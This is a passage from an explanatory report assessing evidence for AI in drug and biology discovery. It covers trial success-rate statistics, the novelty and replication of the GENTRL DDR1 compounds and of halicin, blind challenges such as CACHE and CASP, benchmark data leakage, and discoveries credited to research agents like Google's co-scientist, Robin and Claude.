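| Each drug in its lead disease, 2003–2011 | 39.5% | the same | 60% |
| Every pairing, with missing trials filled in, 2000–2015 | 58.3% | worse | 93% |

Ordinary drugs passing at the cancer baseline rate, the easiest in the table to beat, would still do this well by chance about one time in seven. None of the comparisons gives strong evidence that AI drugs are better or worse.

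The BCG team counted each drug once, however many diseases its developer tried it in. The lead-disease figure of 39.5% is therefore the closest baseline in method, and 29% is too low. But the 39.5% comes from trials that finished more than a decade ago, and the AI list contains a lot of cancer drugs, which usually do worse. A fair baseline is probably between 25% and 40%, which makes the AI drugs' 4 out of 10 average or slightly better.

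Insilico's own researchers wrote in their *Nature Medicine* paper on rentosertib, as quoted by IntuitionLabs, that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II at similar levels to other drugs. That was a fair description of the results, but it isn't evidence that AI makes no difference, because ten drugs were too few to show a moderate improvement even if there was one.

### How many trials would it take?

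Suppose the ordinary Phase II success rate is 30% and AI raises it to 45%. That would be a big improvement, increasing the number of drugs that get through Phase II by half. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.30 \times 0.70} + 0.84\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55}}{0.45 - 0.30}\right)^2 \approx 77$$

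completed Phase II programmes. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real improvement.

This assumes that the 30% baseline is exact and applies to these drugs, and the table above gives reason to doubt both. To compare AI programmes directly with a matched group of conventional ones, researchers would need about 160 programmes in each group.

With only ten programmes, as in BCG's study, at least seven would have to succeed for the result to be significantly better than 30%. A method with a true success rate of 45% would achieve that only about one time in ten, so a study this small would usually fail to detect the improvement.

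A larger effect would take fewer programmes to detect, about 20 if AI doubled the Phase II success rate from 30% to 60%. The BCG result is already slight evidence against a doubling, since ten drugs with a 60% chance each would produce four or fewer successes only about 17% of the time. A rise from 30% to 35% would be almost impossible to detect, because it would take nearly 700 programmes, and the software behind the early ones would be long out of date by the time there were that many.

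The BCG list has only 75 drugs, so it can't provide 77 Phase II results, and if 80% pass Phase I, only 60 will be left. If the 117 candidates on the ASCO list pass Phase I at IQVIA's rate of 75%, about 88 will enter Phase II. Researchers would have to compare their results with the success rate for cancer drugs, which is lower. Companies may therefore already have enough AI drugs in trials to detect an improvement of this size, but by the ASCO count only eight had finished Phase II.

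## Do AI-designed molecules and models hold up in independent tests?

AI's predictions of protein structure hold up very well in independent tests, and so do many of the proteins it designs to stick to a chosen target. Its record is weaker for small molecules aimed at unfamiliar targets. Models that predict how a cell will respond to a genetic change have often done no better than simple arithmetic.

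These tests address an easier question than clinical trials do, usually whether a molecule binds or whether a predicted shape is right. But a laboratory can check hundreds of predictions in a few months, so these tests have produced far more data than trials of AI drugs.

### Insilico's 21-day inhibitor

In 2019 Insilico Medicine announced that a generative model had designed potent inhibitors of DDR1, a kinase involved in scarring, in 21 days. In *Deep learning enables rapid identification of potent DDR1 kinase inhibitors*, Zhavoronkov and colleagues (2019) describe training the model, GENTRL, on a large general collection of molecules and then on known kinase inhibitors, including ones that block DDR1. GENTRL then generated new structures, and a scoring system rewarded those that looked like DDR1 inhibitors and resembled recently patented compounds more than older ones.

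GENTRL produced 30,000 structures. After filtering them, the researchers randomly picked 40 that covered the range of the remaining structures, and from those chose six that looked practical to make. They had the six compounds by day 35 and test results by day 46, so the 21 days cover only the design work. Four of the six blocked the enzyme DDR1, two of them strongly. The best, compound 1, halved the enzyme's activity at a concentration of 10 nanomolar (nM), which is potent enough for a drug.

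Compound 1 looked familiar to people who had worked on kinases. Pat Walters, a computational chemist at Relay Therapeutics, searched the approved drugs for its closest match and found ponatinib, a leukaemia drug. He published his code in *Dissecting the Hype With Cheminformatics* (2019), a post on his blog Practical Cheminformatics. Compound 1 and ponatinib share most of their skeleton. The main differences are that compound 1 has a rigid ring where ponatinib has a flexible link, and lacks ponatinib's tail.

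Ponatinib also blocks DDR1, at 9 nM, and in 2013 chemists had published a study of how related compounds affect DDR1. Walters concluded that compound 1's activity was "not particularly surprising". Walters and Murcko (2020) made the criticism formally in *Assessing the impact of generative AI on medicinal chemistry*, published in the same journal as Insilico's paper.

Insilico's later reply, *After the Paper*, concedes that compound 1 "may have been similar to Ponatinib" but points out that it was new and therefore patentable. It adds that a team with a small budget tests the molecules that are cheapest to make. It also notes that the critics came from Relay, which used a rival approach to drug design, but anyone can run Walters's search and get the same match.

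The reply answers a different criticism. A molecule can be patentable because nobody has made exactly that one before, even if a chemist could easily have thought of it. The budget explains why Insilico tested compound 1, but not why a model trained on DDR1 inhibitors produced a molecule so similar to an existing one.

Insilico's researchers have since made the same complaint about other people's work. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Deep Learning Driven Generative Chemistry*, Ivanenkov, Zagribelnyy and colleagues (2023) reviewed eight studies in which researchers had made and tested AI-generated molecules, and noted that generated structures "frequently resemble examples from the training data set". In one study, the model had learned from 1,030 known inhibitors of the kinase RIPK1. The researchers made eight of its designs, and the best worked well, but Ivanenkov and colleagues found closely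 related molecules in earlier patents and in the training set.

Human chemists also borrow from existing drugs, so this standard may be too strict. CAS, which maintains a large database of chemical structures, found that 78% of the molecules in one AI-designed set had the same basic shape as approved drugs. CAS argued that their novelty should be judged by the same standard as chemists' molecules. The DDR1 result was a success by that standard, because a small team quickly produced a working variation on a known drug, but it wasn't evidence that AI could find inhibitors nobody would have thought of.

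### Halicin

The antibiotic halicin has a better claim to novelty, although AI found a new use for an existing molecule and did not design it. In 2020 Stokes and colleagues at MIT trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules that they had tested against *E. coli*, and used it to rank about 6,000 existing compounds. Halicin, which chemists first made as a possible diabetes drug, scored highly even though it looked unlike ordinary antibiotics. It killed many resistant bacteria in the laboratory and treated two kinds of infection in mice.

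Halicin came from a smaller search than *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics* reports. The paper credits it to a search of more than 100 million molecules, but that was a later search with the same model, which found two other promising antibacterials, according to *Combating Antibacterial Resistance*.

Laboratories with no part in the discovery have confirmed that halicin stops bacteria growing, but they disagree about how much it takes. They measure this with the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), the lowest concentration that prevents visible growth. Three of them tested the same reference strain of *Staphylococcus aureus*:

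- The MIC was 2 µg/mL in *In Vivo Effect of Halicin on Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus-Infected Caenorhabditis elegans*.
- It was 8 µg/mL in the tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin as an effective drug*.
- It was 32 µg/mL in Morocco, where El Belghiti, Hammani and colleagues (2025), in *Halicin*, also tested bacteria from hospital patients.

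Laboratories normally double the concentration at each step of this test, so a twofold difference between results is unremarkable, but a 16-fold difference is large. Differences in method may explain some of it. El Belghiti and colleagues grew their bacteria in a different broth than Zhang and colleagues did. The age of the solution may matter too, since *Assessment of the Antibacterial Efficacy of Halicin against Pathogenic Bacteria* reports that stored halicin was half as potent as fresh halicin against some bacteria.

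At 2 µg/mL, halicin would look like a strong antibiotic, but El Belghiti and colleagues needed 32 or 64 µg/mL to stop 17 of their 18 resistant hospital samples, and doctors might not be able to safely get that much into a patient's blood. Halicin had no effect on the remaining sample, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, even at 256 µg/mL.

Zhang and colleagues also found that rats absorbed halicin poorly and eliminated it quickly. They suggest using it for gut infections, where poor absorption matters less, and it helped mice infected with a gut bacterium. But they injected the drug into the mice's abdomens, so the experiment doesn't show that an oral dose would work. *S. aureus* also became much less sensitive to halicin over 90 days of exposure, with the MIC rising from 8 to 64 µg/mL. The MIT group had seen no resistance in *E. coli* over 30 days, a result people often repeat as if it applied to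 bacteria in general.

Six years after its discovery, halicin hasn't gone beyond laboratory and animal tests, according to *Recent advancements in artificial intelligence applications for the mitigation of antimicrobial resistance*. That is disappointing but not very informative about AI, because companies make little money from new antibiotics and many promising ones stall for lack of funding.

### Antibiotics since halicin

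AI now designs antibiotics as well as picking them from a list. In 2025 Krishnan and colleagues, also at MIT, used generative models to propose more than 36 million compounds. Of the 24 they made, seven killed bacteria selectively. One worked against drug-resistant gonorrhoea in mice, and another against MRSA, a resistant form of *S. aureus*. Both were still being tested in September 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is helping scientists invent new weapons against superbugs* (2026).

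A different gonorrhoea drug came from a search of six million molecules. The researchers tested it on a small device containing living human cells (Nahas, 2026, *Scientists infected a 'vagina on a chip' with gonorrhea*). Such a device may predict what happens in people better than a dish of bacteria, though it can't show how a whole body absorbs and breaks down the drug.

In October 2026 the start-up Radical Numerics announced that doctors had treated a patient with bacteriophages, viruses that attack bacteria, designed by its AI model Omnii-1. Kenneth Bender (2026) reports in *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection* that the patient had an *E. coli* infection that resisted both antibiotics and existing phages. The new phages eliminated the patient's bacteria in the laboratory. But the company hasn't disclosed whether the patient got better, according to EconoTimes'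 *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient* (2026).

Designing a working virus for one person's infection is impressive whatever happened next, and chemists' older methods have no real equivalent. Showing that such phages are a good treatment would require reported outcomes from a series of patients, and preferably a comparison group.

### What does it mean to replicate a result?

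People call an AI discovery "replicated" or "validated" after very different kinds of check. The easiest is to repeat the computation. The paper that introduced *MolFilterGAN*, a program for sorting AI-designed molecules, re-ranked GENTRL's 30,000 structures. The program combined with docking, a standard way of estimating how well a molecule fits a protein, put two of the active compounds in the top six, while docking alone put none there. This suggests a simpler way to filter the molecules, but nobody made a new molecule or learned more about whether compound 1 works.

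To repeat an assay, a laboratory makes or buys the compound and tests it again, as several did with halicin. This can expose a faulty measurement, a contaminated sample or an effect that appears only under one laboratory's conditions. It doesn't show whether enough of the compound reaches the infection or whether patients can tolerate it.

Controlled trials in people are needed to confirm that a drug candidate is useful. BEN-2293 and REC-994 both had real effects on cells in the laboratory but didn't help patients enough. In Niazi's proposed framework, the evidence a model needs depends on how people will use it. Rerunning the code may be enough for a tool that suggests ideas to a chemist, but a prediction that sets the dose in a trial should be checked against clinical data.

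These checks usually begin with a result that someone chose to publish. If a group tests its software on ten targets and writes up only the one that worked, every outside laboratory may confirm that success, and the software could still fail nine times out of ten.

### Blind challenges

A blind challenge deals with this problem by making teams commit to their predictions before they can see the answers. The organisers choose a question, collect predictions by a deadline, run the experiments or reveal unpublished results, and score every entry. Teams can't quietly drop their failures or adjust a model until it gets the right answer.

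The oldest large independent test in this field is CASP, which has tested protein structure prediction since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have measured but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold2's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. This was about as convincing as independent evidence gets that AI could predict the shapes of most single proteins.

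Drug designers need more detail than that. Khairil and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, report that AlphaFold misplaces 7 to 20% of side chains. Side chains are the parts of a protein that stick out from its backbone, and they line the pockets where drugs bind. AlphaFold is also poor at showing how a protein moves, and this movement can open or close those pockets.

#### Finding small molecules

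The CACHE challenges test predictions of ligands, much as CASP tests predictions of protein structures. Each team gets a target protein and nominates up to 100 molecules that it expects to bind. The organisers buy and test the molecules. Teams whose molecules seem to bind can then nominate up to 50 close relatives of each promising one. This second round is a good check on false positives, because some relatives of a real ligand should bind too.

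In the first challenge, 23 teams looked for molecules that bind to part of LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. No such molecules were known. The organisers tested 1,955 molecules, and 73 of them (3.7%) appeared to bind in the first round. After the second round and further tests, only seven families of molecules still appeared to bind. The best bound at 18 micromolar, more than a thousand times weaker than compound 1's effect on DDR1.

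The organisers concluded that recent advances weren't enough to deal with difficult targets. Five of the seven successful teams had used deep learning somewhere in their process, but machine learning mostly reduced the computing the search needed. It found about as much as docking every molecule in a large library.

The second challenge, on a protein that the Covid-19 virus uses to copy itself, gave a similar result. About 14 of the 1,957 molecules bound (0.7%). Two families of molecules bound at under 10 micromolar and blocked the protein's activity. The third challenge used another Covid-19 protein, for which chemists had already published ligands. Over 85% of the 1,739 molecules the teams chose were chemically new, but the best confirmed ones resembled the published ligands. GENTRL's best compound was also too similar to known molecules.

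Atomwise has reported much better results. *AI is a viable alternative to high throughput screening* (2024) describes 318 projects. In most of them, university laboratories tested molecules against their own targets. On average, about 7% of the molecules Atomwise's neural network chose were active, including for proteins with no known ligands. This wasn't a blind challenge, since Atomwise was the only entrant and wrote the report, but outside laboratories did most of the measuring, and the projects covered far more targets than CACHE has.

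Both results can be right, because LRRK2 was an especially hard target and the threshold for calling a molecule active varies. A 7% hit rate means that 93% of the predictions were wrong, which is acceptable when a chemist can buy and test 100 molecules in a few weeks. *Nature meets machine*, a review of AI searches for drugs among natural products, also finds that laboratories confirm only a minority of predicted hits.

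#### Designing proteins that bind

AI does much better when it designs proteins. A protein binder is a small protein, or part of an antibody, made to stick to a target. In 2024 Adaptyv Bio, a Swiss company that tests proteins for others, ran an open contest to design binders for EGFR, a protein that drives several cancers. Cotet and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Crowdsourced Protein Design*.

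| Contest | Target | Designs or molecules tested | Confirmed to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CACHE 1 | Part of LRRK2 | 1,955 small molecules | 7 families |
| CACHE 2 | Covid-19 virus helicase | 1,957 small molecules | 0.7% |
| Adaptyv, round 1 | EGFR | 201 proteins | 5 (2.5%) |
| Adaptyv, round 2 | EGFR | 400 proteins | 53 (13%) |

The second Adaptyv round came only a few months after the first. Its winning design bound EGFR at about 1.2 nM, roughly eight times more tightly than the approved antibody cetuximab did in the same test. The Dutch company Cradle made it by improving cetuximab, so it is a good example of optimisation but not of design from scratch.

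Other groups have designed binders from scratch with high success rates. BindCraft is a free program that designs binders using AlphaFold2. Pacesa and colleagues (2025) reported that 10% to 100% of its tested designs worked, depending on the target. DeepMind's AlphaProteo had success rates of 9% to 88% on seven targets and failed on an eighth. Scientists at the Francis Crick Institute tested some of its binders themselves and confirmed that several stopped the Covid-19 virus from infecting cells.

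Before these methods, researchers often had to test thousands of designs to find one binder. Now, for many targets, a small laboratory can expect to find a good binder by testing a few dozen. Proteins suit AI better than small molecules do, partly because the public database of protein structures contains a huge number of examples of proteins touching each other, all built from the same 20 amino acids. For small molecules, a model has to learn from fewer and more varied examples.

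#### Predicting a drug's other properties

Chemists also want to know how well the body will absorb a molecule and how quickly it will break it down. In early 2025 three open-science projects, ASAP Discovery, Polaris and OpenADMET, released part of the data from a real search for coronavirus drugs and asked teams to predict the rest. More than 65 took part.

*Deep Learning vs Classical Methods in Potency and ADME Prediction* (2025), an analysis by one of the teams, reports that deep learning was clearly better than older machine learning at predicting absorption and breakdown, but that the older methods were still competitive for potency. This is useful to AI companies because absorption and breakdown are among the properties that decide whether a molecule gets through Phase I.

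### When the test resembles the training data

Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are collections of old data with known answers, rather than from blind challenges. Benchmarks are cheap and anyone can use them, but a model can do well by memorizing its training examples if the test questions resemble them. This serious weakness is called data leakage.

Leakage happens easily in chemistry because chemists make molecules in groups of similar variants. Suppose a laboratory publishes 50 variants of one compound and a researcher randomly puts 40 in the training set and 10 in the test set. A model can get the 10 roughly right by copying the values of the most similar training molecules.

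A single average then hides the difference between familiar and unfamiliar cases. Say 80% of the test resembles the training data, and the model is right 90% of the time on those cases but 25% of the time on the others. Its overall score is

$$0.80 \times 0.90 + 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.77.$$

A chemist working on a new kind of target would reasonably expect the model to be right 77% of the time, but it would be right 25% of the time.

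In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber and colleagues (2025) examined a standard benchmark for predicting how tightly a molecule binds. Nearly half of its test cases had a close match in the usual training data. A program that just averaged the answers for the five most similar training examples did about as well on the benchmark as some published neural networks. When Graber and colleagues removed the matches and retrained some of the best models, the scores fell substantially.

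#### Runs N' Poses

Using only test cases published after a model's training data ends doesn't solve the problem, because many new structures show a molecule and a protein similar to ones in the training data. To measure the effect, Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) collected 2,600 newer structures of a protein with a small molecule attached and sorted them by how closely each resembled anything in the training data. They used this benchmark, called Runs N' Poses, to test how well AlphaFold 3 and three similar models predict where the molecule sits in the protein.

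The models were accurate on familiar cases and got steadily worse on less familiar ones. Škrinjar and colleagues concluded that the models had largely memorised how ligands bind. The models did somewhat better with molecules that bind to many different proteins, such as the helper molecules that enzymes use. This makes sense, since training on a molecule in many binding pockets gives a model more to generalise from.

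Newer models have improved on this. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs released results for IsoDDE, which Dubach describes as a single system for predicting structures, binding strength and the location of pockets. On the least familiar cases in Runs N' Poses, it was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. So the failure Škrinjar and colleagues found isn't a permanent limit of the approach. But Isomorphic hasn't released the model, so other laboratories can't try it on their own unpublished structures.

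Outsiders can run Boltz-2, an open model that also predicts binding strength. Niazi reports that it beat every entry in the affinity section of CASP16, which covered 140 protein-ligand pairs, including entries that had taken weeks to prepare. But its developers ran it after the contest was over, so it wasn't a blind entry, and the pairs involved only two proteins. On another benchmark, it came close to the physics-based simulations that Nimbus used for zasocitinib, in about a thousandth of the computing time. That combination of speed and accuracy would be valuable even if the model worked only on well-studied proteins, because companies do so much of their work on those.

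### Predicting what a cell will do

Drug companies also want to predict how a cell will respond when they block a gene or make it more active. Good predictions could help them choose targets, and several AI drugs have failed because of the choice of target. Researchers have trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells to make these predictions.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven of these deep-learning models in *Nature Methods*. They used data from an experiment in which scientists increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 genes pairs, then measured the activity of thousands of other genes. They trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other half.

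The researchers compared them with a formula that just adds the effects of the two genes:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{AB} = \Delta_A + \Delta_B$$

If activating gene A raises a third gene's expression by 2 units and activating gene B raises it by 1, the formula predicts that activating both will raise it by 3. The formula can't predict interactions between A and B, and it doesn't use the data on pairs. All the deep-learning models had larger errors than the formula.

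In a second test, the models predicted the effects of altering single genes that they hadn't seen altered. None consistently beat either a simple linear model or a guess that altering the new gene would have the average effect of altering the others.

The networks may still have learned something despite these results. Altering one gene usually changes most others very little, and the measurements are noisy, so a cautious guess close to the average gets a low error. A model that correctly predicts a few large, important changes but adds some noise elsewhere can score worse. Miller and colleagues (2025) made this argument and reported that deep-learning models "do outperform uninformative baselines on well-calibrated metrics". Their point about the measures seems right, but beating an uninformative guess is a weak test for a model meant to help choose drug targets.

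Later models have met that standard more convincingly. TxPert, from Recursion's research group Valence Labs, does better on unseen genes by using databases of known gene interactions. These databases supply some of what the model would otherwise have to learn from cells. Because they draw on what biologists have already worked out, they should help most with well-studied genes.

The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, ran a blind challenge on the same problem in 2025. It altered 300 genes in human stem cells, gave teams the results for half of them, and kept 100 hidden for the final test. More than 1,000 teams entered, and many of the best combined neural networks with older statistical methods. Some teams raised their scores by transforming their predictions in ways that didn't make them more biologically accurate, and Arc added a prize judged on a wider set of measures.

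## Do discoveries credited to AI research agents hold up?

Most of the well-known discoveries have passed a first laboratory test, though the ideas were usually less new than the announcements suggested. No trial has yet shown that any of them helps patients.

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of research, such as reading papers, forming hypotheses, planning experiments and analysing data. Blind challenges can score a model that answers one kind of question, such as whether a molecule binds, on hundreds of examples. Companies that build agents tend to announce discoveries one at a time, which makes it hard to know how often the agents are wrong. A single discovery can also be correct but old, or new but useless, so the table below separates these questions. (It includes one system, the cell model, that isn't really an agent.)

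| Claim | Was it new? | Was it correct? | What did people do? | Is it useful yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's co-scientist: leukaemia drugs | Mostly not | Yes, in cells | Chose from a shortlist and ran the tests | Not shown |
| Google's co-scientist: liver fibrosis drugs | Partly | Two of three drug classes worked in lab-grown tissue | Framed the problem and ran the tests | Not shown |
| Google's co-scientist: gene transfer in bacteria | A small step beyond published work | Yes | Wrote the question, and already had the answer | Little, since the answer was known |
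| Robin: ripasudil for an eye disease | Partly | Yes, in cells | Ran the experiments and guided the analysis | Not shown |
| Google and Yale's cell model: silmitasertib | Probably | Yes, in cells | Designed the search and ran the tests | Not shown |
| Claude: DNA repeats in viruses | Disputed | The repeats are real, but their function is unknown | Chose the enzyme family and ran the tests | No |
| Claude: protein binders | The designs were new | Yes, in outside laboratories | Wrote a long prompt and made the proteins | Possibly, as research tools |

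### Google's AI co-scientist

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and several agents built on Google's Gemini model work on it. One reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, another criticises them, and a third runs a tournament that compares them in pairs. Other agents combine and refine the winners, and the cycle repeats.

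The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If hypothesis A has rating $R_A$ and hypothesis B has rating $R_B$, the expected chance that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

so a hypothesis rated 200 points higher should win about 76% of the time. The judge in each match is also a language model, so a high rating means that the model prefers the hypothesis, which may or may not be true. Gottweis and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, checked this on difficult science questions with known answers and found that higher-rated answers were more often right. That is encouraging, but nobody knows the answers to the questions that scientists would most like to ask.

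#### Leukaemia

The Google team asked the system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Cancer specialists picked five from its shortlist, and three of the drugs stopped leukaemia cells from growing in the laboratory.

Those three weren't very new ideas. The strongest was binimetinib, a melanoma drug that doctors had already given to leukaemia patients. *Phase II Trial of MEK Inhibitor Binimetinib (MEK162) in RAS-mutant Acute Myeloid Leukemia* (Maiti et al., 2019) reported that the drug did little on its own. Another of the three, cerivastatin, is a cholesterol drug that its maker withdrew in 2001 because it caused fatal muscle damage. The co-scientist's suggestions were correct in that the cells responded, but a leukaemia specialist would have had good reasons not to pursue at least two of them.

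The team then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence in this leukaemia. One of three, an experimental compound called KIRA6, worked in several cell lines, including one at a very low concentration. KIRA6 has a better claim to novelty, but it may not have worked for the reason the system gave. The system proposed it because it blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress. Other researchers had reported in 2019 that it also strongly blocks KIT, a protein that drives some leukaemias, and this may be why the cells died.

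#### Liver fibrosis

Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford used the co-scientist to look for treatments for liver scarring. The co-scientist proposed three classes of drug that change how cells read their DNA. *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan et al., 2025) reports tests of these drugs on organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Two of the three classes reduced scarring. Peltz had also picked two drugs from the literature, and neither worked.

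This is one of the few direct comparisons between an agent and an expert, but it involved only five choices. If the expert and the agent were equally good and two of the five happened to work, both would be the agent's about 30% of the time. One of the successful drug classes blocks a protein called BRD4, which Ding and colleagues had already proposed as a target in a 2015 paper titled *BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis*. The agent seems to have found good ideas in the literature that Peltz had passed over, which would be useful, but a more modest achievement than having the ideas first.

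#### How genes spread between bacteria

The most impressive-looking result came from microbiology. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade studying genetic elements that live inside bacteria and travel between them. These elements build the shell of a virus but not the tail they need to enter a new cell. The group wanted to know how the same elements end up in many different species. Their experiments showed that the elements take tails from a variety of viruses that can enter different bacteria.

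The group hadn't published this when they put the question to the co-scientist. In two days it produced five hypotheses and ranked the right one first. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it didn't.

This was close to a blind test, because the answer wasn't yet public. But Michael Le Page pointed out in *New Scientist* in March 2025 that the scientists had given the system their 2023 paper, which already reported that these elements take tails from viruses. The remaining step was to suggest that the tails come from viruses of different species. Penadés agreed that the pieces had already been published and said the system had put them together.

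The objection greatly weakens the claim of novelty but doesn't eliminate it. Experts who had read the 2023 paper, including those who wrote it, still needed experiments to settle the question. The system ran no experiments, and it produced five hypotheses, so someone without the results would have had to test several. It might have saved the group time by suggesting which to test first. Penadés also said his group hadn't considered one of the other four hypotheses and had since started to study it.

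### Robin and ripasudil

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built Robin to handle more of the research cycle. According to Clinical Laboratory International, Robin's Crow and Falcon agents search the literature, and its Finch agent analyses laboratory results and proposes follow-up experiments.

The team asked Robin about dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Crow read several hundred papers, and Robin proposed helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris, which they do less well in people with the disease. Robin then listed drugs that might help, and scientists tested some of them in cells. Finch's analysis picked out a laboratory compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. In a second round, Robin suggested similar drugs, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

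Robin therefore used the results of one experiment to choose the next, which the co-scientist hadn't done in the Google examples. People still did all the laboratory work, and Finch relied on prompts from experts who understood the data. In a commentary in *Nature*, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine called the process "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step", according to Clinical Laboratory International. The phrase is accurate but could easily be misread to mean that AI did every step.

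FutureHouse said that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration before, which may be true of that exact drug and disease. But Zandi and colleagues had linked ROCK to macular degeneration in 2015, in *ROCK-Isoform-Specific Polarization of Macrophages Associated with Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, and stem cell researchers had already been using a ROCK blocker to grow this type of retinal cell. Robin's contribution was to connect a known type of drug with a plausible mechanism in a related form of the disease.

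*Nature* published the work on 19 May 2026, together with a paper on a second system, apparently Google's co-scientist, that worked on leukaemia. Peer reviewers have now examined the methods, which is an improvement on a preprint, but reviewers don't repeat experiments, and no outside laboratory appears to have published a repeat. Helping cells in a dish clear more debris over a few hours might not slow a disease that develops over years, and ripasudil eye drops might not deliver enough of the drug to the back of the eye.

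### Silmitasertib and the cell model

In October 2025 Google and Yale announced that an AI model had generated a new hypothesis about cancer. The model, C2S-Scale, turns a cell into a "sentence" by listing the names of its genes from most to least active. This lets a language model learn from millions of cells as it would from text, and predict how the list will change when a drug is added.

Many tumours escape the immune system because they display too few fragments of their proteins on their surface. Interferon, a signalling molecule, increases this display. The researchers wanted a drug that would strongly amplify a weak interferon signal but have almost no effect without one. They simulated more than 4,000 drugs under both conditions, and silmitasertib, an experimental cancer drug that blocks an enzyme called CK2, stood out.

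The laboratory test matched the prediction closely. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on the display, a low dose of interferon had a small effect, and the two together increased it by about 50%. The model hadn't seen this type of cell in training.

People designed this search, including the clever comparison between the two conditions, so it is weak evidence on whether AI can do research independently. The idea looks fairly new. Researchers already knew that CK2 affects the immune system. Hashimoto and colleagues reported in 2018 that blocking it made immunotherapy work better in mice, but they attributed this to an effect on immune cells. Google said that nobody had reported silmitasertib increasing this display on tumour cells.

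Models that predict how cells respond have often been less accurate than simple formulas, so it matters a lot whether silmitasertib was the one success among two predictions tested or among twenty. Google says 10 to 30% of the drugs the model picked were already known from the literature to have this kind of effect, which suggests the list was better than random. There appears to be no published trial of the combination in patients. Silmitasertib has already been through early cancer trials, so a company could start a trial of the combination sooner than it could with a new molecule.

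### Anthropic's DNA repeats

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a new biology laboratory and its first result. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company credits Claude with finding the system "autonomously", with only high-level direction from its scientists.

Scientists prompted Claude to search a huge collection of DNA for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours. They gathered around 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. The search used about 210 million tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes), according to 张's (2026) article *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. That is about 220,000 tokens per agent, roughly the length of two novels.

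One agent was looking at the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria when it found a row of evenly spaced repeats. It compared them with known families, counted them, searched the literature and submitted the system for human review. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the family ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. An ART system consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so the claimed discovery is the repeats and the partner gene.

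Anthropic's scientists then did the laboratory work. When one of these viruses infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the array produced large amounts of distinct short RNAs.

#### What does it do?

Nobody knows what ART's repeats do. ART's resemblance to CRISPR attracted so much attention because both have an array of repeats that produces short RNAs, and CRISPR's RNAs guide an enzyme to a particular stretch of DNA. But ART hasn't been shown to edit genes or guide anything. The experiment only rules out the possibility that the repeats are inactive. To find out what they do, scientists would have to remove the array and see how the virus changes, and look for the targets of the short RNAs.

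The comparison with CRISPR annoyed some biologists. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026). Eli Lilly's chief executive endorsed the post. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results were preliminary and "don't demonstrate gene editing", as quoted in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

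The history of CRISPR supports both sides. Scientists described its repeats in 1987, showed in 2007 that the system protects bacteria from viruses, and turned it into a gene editor in 2012. An odd pattern can therefore become enormously valuable, but that can take 25 years of other people's work, and most odd patterns never become valuable at all. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR editing, called ART "genuinely intriguing" and worth further study, which seems about right.

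#### Who found it first?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, an expert on these enzymes, says his team had already found the pattern. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that the researchers say they had studied the same structures since 2022. *UG/Abi*, by Mestre, Gao and colleagues, including Zhang, had surveyed a large family of the enzymes in bacteria.

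Mestre had also used Claude extensively and kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private account. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding". He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't show that it did. He thinks it more likely that people contributed more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

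Anthropic denies that Claude learned from Mestre's chats, although Recul notes that the company didn't answer CNN's request for comment. Since 2025, Anthropic's terms have let it train on consumers' chats if their settings allow it. Whether Claude learned from Mestre's chats therefore depends partly on his settings, which only he and Anthropic can check.

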